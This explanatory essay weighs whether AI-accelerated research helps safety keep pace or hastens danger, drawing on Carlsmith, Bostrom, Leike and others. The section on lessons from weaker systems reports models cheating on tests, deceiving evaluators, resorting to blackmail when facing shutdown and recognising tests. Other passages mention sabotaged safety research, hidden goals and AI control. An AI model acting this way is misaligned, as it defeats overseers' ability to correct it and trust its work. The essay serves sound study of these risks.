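# Does AI that makes researchers more productive help solve AI safety in time, or bring the danger closer?

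## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals nobody intended. For most of the field's history, people themselves did both this work and the work of making AI more capable. At the companies that build the most advanced systems, AI agents now write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this delegation AI R&D automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to.

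Researchers disagree about how this affects safety. Some expect AI to make safety research more productive too, so that people can make each generation of systems safe before the next one arrives. Others expect safety to fall further behind, because the same tools also speed up the work that makes AI dangerous, probably by more. A third group thinks the outcome is still open and depends on what developers use the tools for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list whether safety research will keep pace among the main uncertainties about automation, and note that it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much productivity as other teams do.

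### Two kinds of research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for example through better training methods or more efficient algorithms. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Its best-known branch is alignment, which tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Safety research also includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes, and testing models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.

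Safety research and capabilities research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully removes one source of harm and also makes a better product. The two fields also share most of their tools. In the essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that alignment researchers can use the same AI tools for coding, writing and brainstorming as everyone else. A better coding agent therefore doesn't favour either kind of research by itself. How much each gains depends on how much of its work the agent can do.

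### Labour uplift and progress speed-up

A company's claim that AI has made its staff four times as productive could mean several things. Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines the uplift as fourfold if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, without burnout. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold uplift to a time-warp bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That is worth much more than ten times the staff, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

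Other figures are easy to mistake for labour uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this is not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. People also change what they do once a task takes less time. In a May note on this change, METR (2026) separated the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they now choose to do, and the gain in the value of their work. For example, a researcher who used to draw one chart a week might now have an AI agent draw forty. Drawing forty by hand would take most of a year, so the time saved on the new tasks looks enormous, but the extra thirty-nine charts may improve the research only slightly.

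Progress speed-up is the number of times faster a field's results improve. It is usually smaller than the labour uplift, because research also needs things that AI assistance does not multiply, above all computing power for experiments. Redwood Research works through the arithmetic with a standard formula from economics:

speed of AI research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experimental computing power)^0.45

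With a fourfold labour uplift and no extra computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. On the post's assumptions, such research accounts for only two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which go no faster than before. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third), and doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of about 5.3. The exponents behind these figures are guesses. The post calls any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

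Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the labour uplift it would require. If labour and computing power matter equally, that uplift is roughly four to nine times at the start. After some months it rises to perhaps ten times, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each new one takes more work. A constant uplift would therefore speed up progress by less and less. All these figures describe capabilities research, and labour may produce results at quite a different rate in safety research.

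### Timelines and takeoff

Timelines are estimates of when AI of a given level will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

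Takeoff is the period between when AI can do most AI research and when it far surpasses human experts. It may be fast or slow. The worry about a fast takeoff is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more research.

Timelines and takeoff speed can vary separately, though commentators often conflate them. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The difference matters a good deal for safety. With short timelines and a slow takeoff, people would have little time to prepare but a long time to work with very capable AI. With long timelines and a fast takeoff, they would have many years of mostly human research,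 then almost no time to work with the most capable AI.

### Differential progress

Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed the idea behind the third position in *Existential risks*, a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He called the policy "differential technological development". Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for a few technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he argued that people have some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. They should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

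In the AI debate, differential progress means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible". Chan and colleagues give an AI example in which forecasting when and how attackers will strike proves easier to automate than building weapons of mass destruction. In that case, automation gives defenders more protection at any given level of threat.

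Bostrom's 2002 paper applied the idea to superintelligence and put it among the technologies to speed up. Bostrom argued that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Whether AI belongs with the protective technologies or the dangerous ones depends on whether people can make it safe in time, and the camps disagree about that.

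### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gave "in time" a more precise meaning in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). If the power of AI systems is placed on a single scale, a developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most capable AI it could build and use safely with current knowledge. The developer knows how to handle everything it has made as long as the frontier stays within the safety range, and danger begins when the frontier passes it.

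Safety research raises the upper limit of the range. Two abilities also help keep the frontier inside it: knowing where the limit is, which Carlsmith calls risk evaluation, and stopping short of it, which he calls capability restraint. He compares the problem to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the rock. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety research) and a weak torch to find it with (risk evaluation), and they must be willing to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). AI assistance could improve both safety research and risk evaluation, but it also speeds up capability development. Carlsmith therefore describes a contest between two feedback loops, one for capabilities and one for safety.

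This is a toy model, as Carlsmith says. Real capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability, so the safety range depends on how much risk one will accept. There are also several developers, each with its own frontier and range, and one careless company can undo the caution of the rest. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* argued that what a company could run safely if it did everything right may be far beyond what a real company, with ordinary failures of coordination, will manage. The commenter also doubted that the two lines move independently. Carlsmith agreed that they don't, but defended the simplification as worth the loss of subtlety. The model is good enough for the question of speed, as long as we remember that an actual company's safety range is probably lower than the theoretical one.

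### A worked example

As an illustration, with round numbers not taken from any forecast, suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the present pace. Safety work takes six years of research, plus three years that can't be shortened, in which people gain experience with the safeguards in use and governments and companies build new institutions around them. Safety is then ready at year 9. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety range reaches the dangerous level a year before the capability frontier does.

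| Speed of research | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Year 10 | Year 9 (6 + 3) | One year early |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6 (3 + 3) | One year late |
| Capabilities twice as fast, safety four times | Year 5 | Year 4.5 (1.5 + 3) | Half a year early |

Doubling the speed of both capabilities and safety research turns a one-year margin into a one-year shortfall. Danger arrives five years sooner and safety only three, because safety's incompressible years don't get shorter. If capabilities research goes *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, safety arrives first only when 6/*s* + 3 is less than 10/*c*. If both speed up equally, the margin is gone once research goes a third faster, and any further speed-up puts safety further behind danger.

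Speeding up safety research more than capabilities research fixes this, up to a point. With capabilities research at double speed, safety research has to go more than three times as fast. At triple speed, danger arrives after three years and four months, and safety research would have to go more than eighteen times as fast to fit into the four months left after the three incompressible years. If capabilities research goes slightly faster still, danger arrives before those three years are over, and no amount of help for safety researchers is enough. Only slowing capabilities research or finding a way to shorten those three years would still work.

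Chan and colleagues think that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, since understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years. But they allow that rapid progress could spur governments to act, and that better AI forecasting could help institutions adapt, so the three years might shrink somewhat.

The case is simpler when safety has no incompressible part and depends only on research. Suppose danger arrives in year 10 and safety in year 12. Doubling the speed of both brings danger to year 5 and safety to year 6, so safety is still late, by one year instead of two. Speeding both up equally never changes the order. The world is exposed for half as long, which is some gain, but capabilities advance twice as fast during that year, so the frontier overshoots the safety range by as much as before.

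Capabilities can have incompressible years too. If four of the original ten go into building chip factories and data centres, which AI assistance does not speed up, then doubling the speed of all research brings danger at year 7. Safety is ready at year 6, so it is in time again. Whether a general speed-up is good or bad for safety depends on the relative speed of the two kinds of research and on how much of each path AI cannot shorten.

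### The points in dispute

People disagree about five things. The first is the size of the gains, since a company can have a tenfold labour uplift while its pace of progress only doubles. The second is whether safety research shares in the gains. Chan and colleagues suspect that it may benefit less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. The third is whether safety research done by AI agents can be trusted. The agents could produce a lot of work that is subtly wrong or that they have sabotaged, which would only appear to raise the safety range. The fourth is whether there will be enough time to use the gains. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is able enough to help greatly with safety but not yet able to overpower humanity, and he is unsure whether it will exist or last long enough to be useful. The fifth is who decides where the gains go, since the developers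 who would have to devote computing power and AI labour to safety are also competing to build more capable models.

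## The case that AI help will make systems safe step by step

The optimistic case predates the AI tools it now relies on. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if people became cleverer, for instance through genetic selection. Cleverer people would be more likely to solve the control problem, his name for the problem of making a superintelligence do what people want. But they would also build machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to solve the problem. Bostrom asked which effect would be larger, and he thought most of his answer would apply equally to non-biological ways of improving people's thinking, of which AI assistants are one.

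### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom began by imagining a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything equally. It would make no difference, because the same events would happen in the same order and nobody inside the world would notice. A speed-up matters only if it affects some processes more than others. AI assistance has this uneven effect, since it speeds up research but leaves much of politics and law at its old pace.

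Whether people should want faster technological change depends on the kind of risk they face. Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so it adds up over time. A soldier whose head is above the parapet runs a state risk, and so does a planet with no defence against asteroids. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, state risks are a reason to hurry, but step risks create no general presumption for hurrying or for delay.

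Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk, at least if takeoff is fast. The risk would then depend on how well people had prepared by the time the step came. He also thought the present state risk was low enough that waiting another decade would add little danger. Taken alone, these two points favour going slower. To justify making people cleverer, he had to show that they would be better prepared for the step despite having fewer years to prepare.

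Bostrom argued that the value of extra time depends on how people prepare for a danger. Suppose a new weapon will give every future war a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation. People would have to learn not to fight wars, which takes decades of experience, and being cleverer would only bring the weapon sooner. He thought the control problem was different because it calls for foresight and theoretical insight, and nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion beforehand. The number of years therefore matters less than how much progress people have made on control by the time superintelligence arrives and how skilled they are at applying it.

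Greater intelligence clearly improves the skill. Bostrom saw two reasons to expect it to help progress too, even though people might seem likely to make the same discoveries in less time. First, people can build AI largely by trial and error, so years of patient work can partly replace brilliance, while the control problem may require exceptional thought. Second, more capable people would be more likely to recognize that the control problem matters and prioritize it. He tentatively concluded that making people smarter was desirable as far as the dangers of an intelligence explosion were concerned.

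*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's arguments, connects the principle of differential development to both sides. People could slow cognitive enhancement because it leads to superintelligence, or refuse to slow it because it prepares them for superintelligence. The choice depends on whether Bostrom is right that greater intelligence helps people control AI more than it helps them develop it.

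That claim applies less well to today's AI agents than to cleverer people. The agents are most useful for writing code and running experiments. Bostrom expected this kind of trial and error to matter more for building AI than for controlling it, so by his reasoning the agents should help capabilities research more than safety research. Today's optimists have a different reason for hope, which is that much of safety research has itself become experimental.

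### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith calls his version of the case "AI for AI safety". It covers any strategy that relies heavily on future AI labour to deal with the alignment problem, without waiting for a radical advance by human researchers. He describes two feedback loops that run side by side.

The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement in which people still do part of the work. Left unchecked, it can quickly push the capability frontier past the safety range.

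In the safety loop, people use AI systems that they can already use safely to work on safety. The results let people safely use more capable systems, which then do better safety work. Carlsmith sees two ways for this loop to keep the capabilities loop safe. It can outpace the capabilities loop, by extending the safety range so fast that the frontier never passes it. Or it can restrain the capabilities loop, by making people better at recognising danger and at stopping when they need to. Carlsmith points out that restraint also slows the safety loop, because safety researchers don't get better AI workers while developers hold the frontier still.

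Carlsmith's list of jobs for AI labour goes well beyond alignment research:

| Goal | What AI labour could do |
|---|---|
| Safety progress | Propose, run and interpret alignment experiments; check other models' reasoning for signs of cheating; secure the world's software against rogue AI; detect AI manipulation; develop vaccines and quick diagnostic tests against engineered diseases |
| Risk evaluation | Design and run tests for dangerous abilities; build deliberately flawed models for study; assess a developer's argument that its system is safe; forecast what the next systems will be able to do |
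| Capability restraint | Advise decision-makers on the consequences of going ahead; find deals that rival developers or countries would accept; design ways to verify that they keep their promises, such as monitoring built into chips |

Some of this work is easier to check than alignment research. Forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, which gives developers a clear score for training a forecasting system. People can also check a mathematical proof that a program has no security flaw of a certain kind, without having to trust the proof's author. The safety loop could therefore bring some benefit even if AI turned out to be bad at alignment research, although Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use.

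Carlsmith also argues that safety researchers would gain nothing by refusing to use AI labour. He calls such a refusal "reverse d/acc", after the programmer Vitalik Buterin's name for his version of differential progress, because everyone else would go on using AI and only safety would slow down. In the earlier worked example, when AI doubled the speed of all research, safety was ready one year after danger arrived. If capabilities research doubles its speed while safety researchers abstain, danger still arrives in year 5, but safety is not ready until year 9, four years too late.

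This is a strong argument for using AI tools that already exist. It doesn't show that building them sooner was a good idea, or that safety research will gain enough from them, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. He regards restraint as extremely important even if AI can do alignment research, and he lists the danger that work on "AI for AI safety" will speed up capabilities. But he doubts that the world can sustain a long global pause, so he thinks any strategy that relies only on restraint or on human researchers needs a strong justification. Someone more hopeful about a pause would require less.

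### One generation at a time

According to the stepwise argument, the safety loop might work because researchers can study a system they still understand, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. That way, they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence unaided.

Bostrom described an early version in another chapter of *Superintelligence*. He imagined digital minds with good motives, whose makers want to enhance their abilities without corrupting those motives. The makers first enhance a few. Unenhanced colleagues then study the results, and the rest receive the enhancement only if these reviewers find nothing wrong. In each review, the reviewers are only slightly less capable than the minds they study.

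Bostrom also imagined a hierarchy in which weaker supervisors watch over stronger subordinates, with humans at the top. If each layer of supervisors is half the size of the layer below, the supervisors never outnumber the workers (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on approaches 1), so supervision would at most double the computing needed. He thought a project without close competitors could accept this, but he was unsure whether the hierarchy would be stable.

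In a second essay, Carlsmith gives the process a milestone, the "alignment MVP". The term is Jan Leike's, after the "minimum viable product" that start-ups build first. An alignment MVP is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and continue with its help.

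Anyone who could take the first route could also take the second, because building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might also be able to build an alignment MVP without being able to align a superintelligence themselves. If both routes are possible, the one with AI help is probably faster, because developers can run many copies of an AI researcher. Carlsmith says that he used to judge the difficulty of alignment by imagining humans doing it alone, but that he now considers this the wrong question, since nobody expects humans to build superintelligence without AI help.

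This comparison shows that the easier route exists, but not that anyone will complete it in time. An alignment MVP might arrive only weeks before something far more capable, or perhaps no amount of expert-level research would solve the problem. Carlsmith allows for both, and adds that even in the second case automated researchers could help by producing evidence of the danger, which might persuade people not to build superintelligence.

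An alignment MVP also doesn't require humans to hand over control. They could let automated research run while they review the results, and step in only when they find a problem.

The same stepwise reasoning applies within alignment research. Carlsmith divides research by how people judge its results. In some work they only check whether a number went up. In ordinary science they test hypotheses with experiments or check proofs. In conceptual work, such as philosophy, they can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and they often fail to agree. A good deal of alignment research resembles ordinary science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. AI systems could then run very large numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, look inside it and detect deception. Better tools for doing this would put people in a stronger position to trust AI with the conceptual part.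 Carlsmith expects experiments to make the rest of the problem manageable, whereas Bostrom saw little room for experiment in the control problem.

### Lessons from weaker systems

The stepwise argument also relies on people learning from failures in weak systems how to prevent failures in strong ones. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment effort before moving to Anthropic, offers recent evidence of this in *Alignment is not solved*. He says he was "pretty nervous" early in 2025. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and several new models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests. OpenAI's o1 deceived people at high rates in evaluations, and most models would resort to blackmail in tests where humans planned to shut them down.

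Anthropic's researchers responded with new training data aimed at this last kind of behaviour. Its rate in their tests fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there in later models. Results also improved on broader tests, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better than Sonnet 4.5, which had done much better than the models from May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period. Leike's main lesson was that simple interventions work very well.

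The episode followed the pattern that optimists hope for. More capable models showed new failures, researchers noticed them while the models were still too weak to do great harm, and the next models behaved better. But the tests may not have measured this improvement accurately. Leike calls them very imperfect, though the best available. Some models recognised that they were being tested, which can make them behave better than they otherwise would. When Anthropic removed training data that had encouraged this recognition, Opus 4.5 became less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike took this as a sign that most of the improvement was real.

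Leike reaches a similar conclusion to Carlsmith's about superintelligence. Human researchers need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They can understand its work because alignment research is their own field. If humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, he argues, a model of equal ability could too.

He expects this model to emerge from many small improvements. During 2025, Claude went from writing some of his colleagues' research code to writing almost all of it. It also took over most of the reading of test transcripts and passed the brainstorming interview Anthropic gives applicants for its alignment team.

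### The laboratories' plans

OpenAI was the first of the three leading laboratories discussed here to centre its safety work on the idea. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host summed up the plan as making one trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

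The team planned to align this first researcher in three stages. It would first use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them alone, and study how models extend what they learn to tasks nobody can supervise. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could catch them.

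OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after it was formed. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything near the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". In reply to Leike, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described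 an approach that put more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about future ones. The team's end is weak evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, because OpenAI never tried the plan at the scale it had announced. But it shows that a developer can adopt the stepwise argument without supplying the resources it requires.

Google DeepMind gives automation a smaller role. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) contrast their approach with OpenAI's and describe automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main aim. They focus on methods that developers can add to current systems at short notice, because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

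Even so, Shah and colleagues expect AI to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety eventually, because humans alone could not keep up. Researchers would start with AI assistance and hand over harder tasks as systems improved. To keep human judgement useful, they propose "amplified oversight". In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges, which alerts the human to errors too subtle to notice unaided. They also expect the handover to be a riskier period, with faster progress and less time for people to make decisions.

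Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that AI models now help develop their successors. To keep pace, the company wants to know whether they can give alignment researchers the same kind of help. The company's first experiment studied how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves.

Anthropic chose this problem partly because better ways of learning from a weak supervisor might help people train automated researchers to judge work that has no simple score. Those researchers could then take on a wider range of safety problems. The company stresses that the experiment does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists and that people still have to inspect their results and methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later studied whether AI agents can correct known alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers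 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they write that automation may speed up progress toward aligned AI but that it is hard to measure whether it does. Anthropic calls their results early positive signals.

### What has to go right

All these plans depend on AI improving gradually. Shah and colleagues think developers would very probably overlook some major problem if they went in a single step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human labour. The researchers therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general ability will not jump suddenly by a large amount as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

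*An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a forum post, describes another advantage of gradual progress. It argues that the first AI able to transform the economy will be the least capable AI that can do so, and that people could have it do their "alignment homework" while it is still too weak to seize power. A commenter replied that most of the danger comes from the superintelligences that follow a few years later. The post's writer agreed, and claimed only that automated alignment research looks viable and important, not that it will succeed by default. Another forum post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, gives a similar sequence as one plausible story, in which people first create a reliably aligned replacement for human researchers, which then resolves the remaining difficulties.

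Gradual steps may still pass quickly. Shah and colleagues measure continuity against computing power and research effort, and they explicitly assume no limit on progress per calendar year. If AI research went ten times as fast, a year's worth of small steps would fit into about five weeks. They propose giving AI more of the safety work so that people can still notice problems and respond. This helps with analysis and experiments, but not with failures that appear only after months of ordinary use. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" could also pass too quickly to be much use.

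Researchers also have to notice failures before they become dangerous. The bad behaviour seen in models in early 2025 was easy to find, partly because the models did little to hide it. Bostrom worried about small flaws that every review misses and that become apparent only once a system is superintelligent, and about systems that hide their goals while people are watching.

Small chances of failure add up over many steps. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on good motives to the next, and no one corrects any mistakes, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. These figures are illustrative. Optimists can fairly object that researchers often correct mistakes, as Anthropic's did in 2025, though they can correct only the mistakes they find.

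Finally, the lessons learned from weaker systems have to apply to stronger ones. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can understand what their models produce. Once they can't, he expects that many current methods won't work the same way. He thinks humans will never have to face this problem directly, because the automated researcher will do so for them. That researcher will need good judgement about work that is hard to score, and Leike admits that his colleagues made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite spending much of the year on them. If AI never acquires this judgement, he suggests having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would weed out chance results, but not results caused by a flaw in the experiment's design.

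## The case that AI help mainly brings the danger closer

Few pessimists deny that AI can help safety researchers, but they think the stepwise argument makes the wrong comparison. It shows that safety researchers get more done with AI than without it, but people's safety depends on how much of that research is finished when each new level of capability arrives. AI help can speed up the research and still leave less of it finished at each level.

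Four arguments support the view that AI help mainly brings the danger closer, and someone can reject one and keep the others. They concern where the productivity gains go, how long each model stays in use, how much safety work can be sped up, and whether people can rely on unaligned AI to do alignment research.

### Where the gains go by default

A better research tool mostly helps people do more of what they already do, which at AI companies is mostly capabilities research. Suppose a company has 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, and AI doubles what each of them gets done. The company has in effect gained another 90 capabilities researchers and another 10 safety researchers, although nobody decided to favour capabilities.

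This alone doesn't change which field finishes first, since both now go twice as fast. The argument also needs the premise that a growing share of the work will go to capabilities as AI does more of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) support this premise in *Against racing to AGI*, where they argue that fierce competition gives developers an incentive to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities and into fending off rivals. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as able as the best humans in every intellectual field.) AI labour is also easier to redirect than human labour. A company would need time to retrain an interpretability researcher as a chip engineer, but it can switch computing power from safety agents to capabilities agents in an afternoon.

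*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an early 2023 forum post by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, argues that investment, publications, prestige and benchmark scores all reward capabilities work far more than alignment work. It adds that any group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else, so the most optimistic group sets the pace. The researchers concluded that people should demand overwhelming evidence before accepting that an advance in capabilities is good for alignment.

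A commenter who had worked at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety, and on DeepMind's alignment team did not recognise this description. The commenter replied that alignment researchers are more likely to feel uncomfortable about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and to feel social pressure to work on safety. But the commenter agreed that the wider world rewards capabilities. That concession matters more than the disagreement, because the people who allocate a company's computing power answer to investors and customers, whatever its safety researchers feel.

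### The service life of a model

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main argument about speed is that if AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers can use AI of any given level for only half as long, because developers replace each model twice as quickly. Researchers can therefore expect to make less progress at every level, and less in total by the time a dangerous level arrives.

Suppose developers release a new generation of models every year, and three generations remain before the dangerous one. Safety researchers then have 36 months to work with those models. If development goes twice as fast, they have 18. They lose a larger share of their useful time if they need two months to test each new model and learn what they can trust it with. Each generation then gives them ten useful months at the old speed but only four at the new one, so the total over three generations falls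 from 30 months to 12.

The paper is about countries and companies that race, and it assumes that safety researchers keep working at the same rate. That assumption is reasonable when the extra speed comes from money, chips or haste, but less so when it comes from AI tools that safety researchers also use. If the tools double the speed of both safety and capabilities research, safety researchers do twice as much per month for half as many months, and the total is unchanged except for the time lost in getting to know each model. The total depends mainly on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities research. The service-life argument therefore applies in full to racing, but it counts against AI help mainly where capabilities research gains more from that help than safety research does.

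Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that alignment researchers need frontier models, both to study and to work with, so slowing AI would slow alignment too. This is partly right, because researchers would wait longer for better models on a slower schedule. But they would also have longer to use each model, and the service-life argument is about that period of use.

Racing reduces how much safety research gets done at each level of capability, and it also makes much of that research less useful. Tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden goals and forecasts of AI progress all produce warnings, which do little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Methods for overseeing a model are also of little use if they reveal that it is acting maliciously and the company releases it anyway. AI control, a set of techniques for getting useful work from a model that may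 be misaligned, is likely to work only up to a certain level of capability, so developers relying on it would have to stop at that level.

Nobody knows how much research is needed to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as a bet that the technical problems are easy enough to solve with less labour. If they are, losing months of research time won't matter much.

### Work that runs on calendar time

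Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and a technical solution to alignment by itself removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. Whoever controls AGI could still use it to dominate everyone else, a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of AI-driven disruptions could wear society down until it collapses, and competition could lead people to voluntarily hand over power to AI bit by bit.

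People would have to meet these dangers largely with laws, treaties and institutions. A democracy needs time to pass a law, and more time if the public is to debate it properly. Institutions and habits also adapt slowly to new technology. In the earlier worked example, the three years that AI couldn't shorten represent this kind of work. Racing makes this work more urgent and also harder, because companies that fear imitation keep their research secret, and the public can't debate research it doesn't know about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help a little, since language models have shown some ability to improve political discussion. But they find it implausible that progress in machine learning would be enough to produce, for instance, an agreement between the United States and China that removes the loser's reason to start a war.

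Computer security is a more concrete case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale on which a company at the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the companies couldn't reach level four or five in a few months. AI would speed up some of this work, since agents can find and repair software flaws, but it would help less with vetting staff and rebuilding data centres.

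Some developers accept the general point. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

### Faster now, slower later

All this assumes that a speed-up today brings dangerous AI closer by a comparable amount. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* started a useful dispute about that assumption.

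The Conjecture researchers were answering two defences of work that advances capabilities. One is that somebody else would soon have done it anyway. The other is that it prevents an overhang, abilities that existing technology makes possible but nobody has yet developed. An overhang is dangerous because people may develop them all at once, and a sudden jump is harder to prepare for than steady progress.

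The Conjecture researchers thought overhangs were worth keeping. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having a model write out its reasoning step by step. They said that for a few years, few people outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick. Once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and capabilities rose significantly. On this view, it was useful that the trick stayed obscure for those years, because that delayed the rise in capabilities.

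The Conjecture researchers also drew a graph in which a small early gain on an exponential curve brings dangerous AI much sooner. Commenters objected that the "small" gain in the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. If capabilities grow exponentially, a discovery worth one year of the whole field's progress brings every later milestone forward by only one year. The same is true of any curve on which the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached. The researchers answered that they meant the graph only to illustrate compounding.

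The commenters were right about single discoveries, but an AI research assistant speeds up research for as long as people use it. Its effect therefore grows with the time remaining.

Paul Christiano made the more important reply. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind many AI assistants, and the post had criticised his defence of it. He answered in the comments that faster progress now tends to lead to slower progress later, and thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring overall timelines forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on growing investment, better chips, newly trained researchers and people building products. Improvements in AI spur all of these, but they take time, so they hold progress back later.

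On these figures, people lose a year now and get half a year back nearer the end. If a year near the end is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the gain offsets the loss. In general, if people regain a share *r* of the lost year, and later time is worth *v* times as much as present time, the speed-up does no net harm when *r* × *v* is at least 1.

| Share of the lost year regained | How many times more valuable later time must be to break even |
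|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.3 |
| Half | 2 |
| A quarter | 4 |
| A tenth | 10 |
| None | No value is enough |

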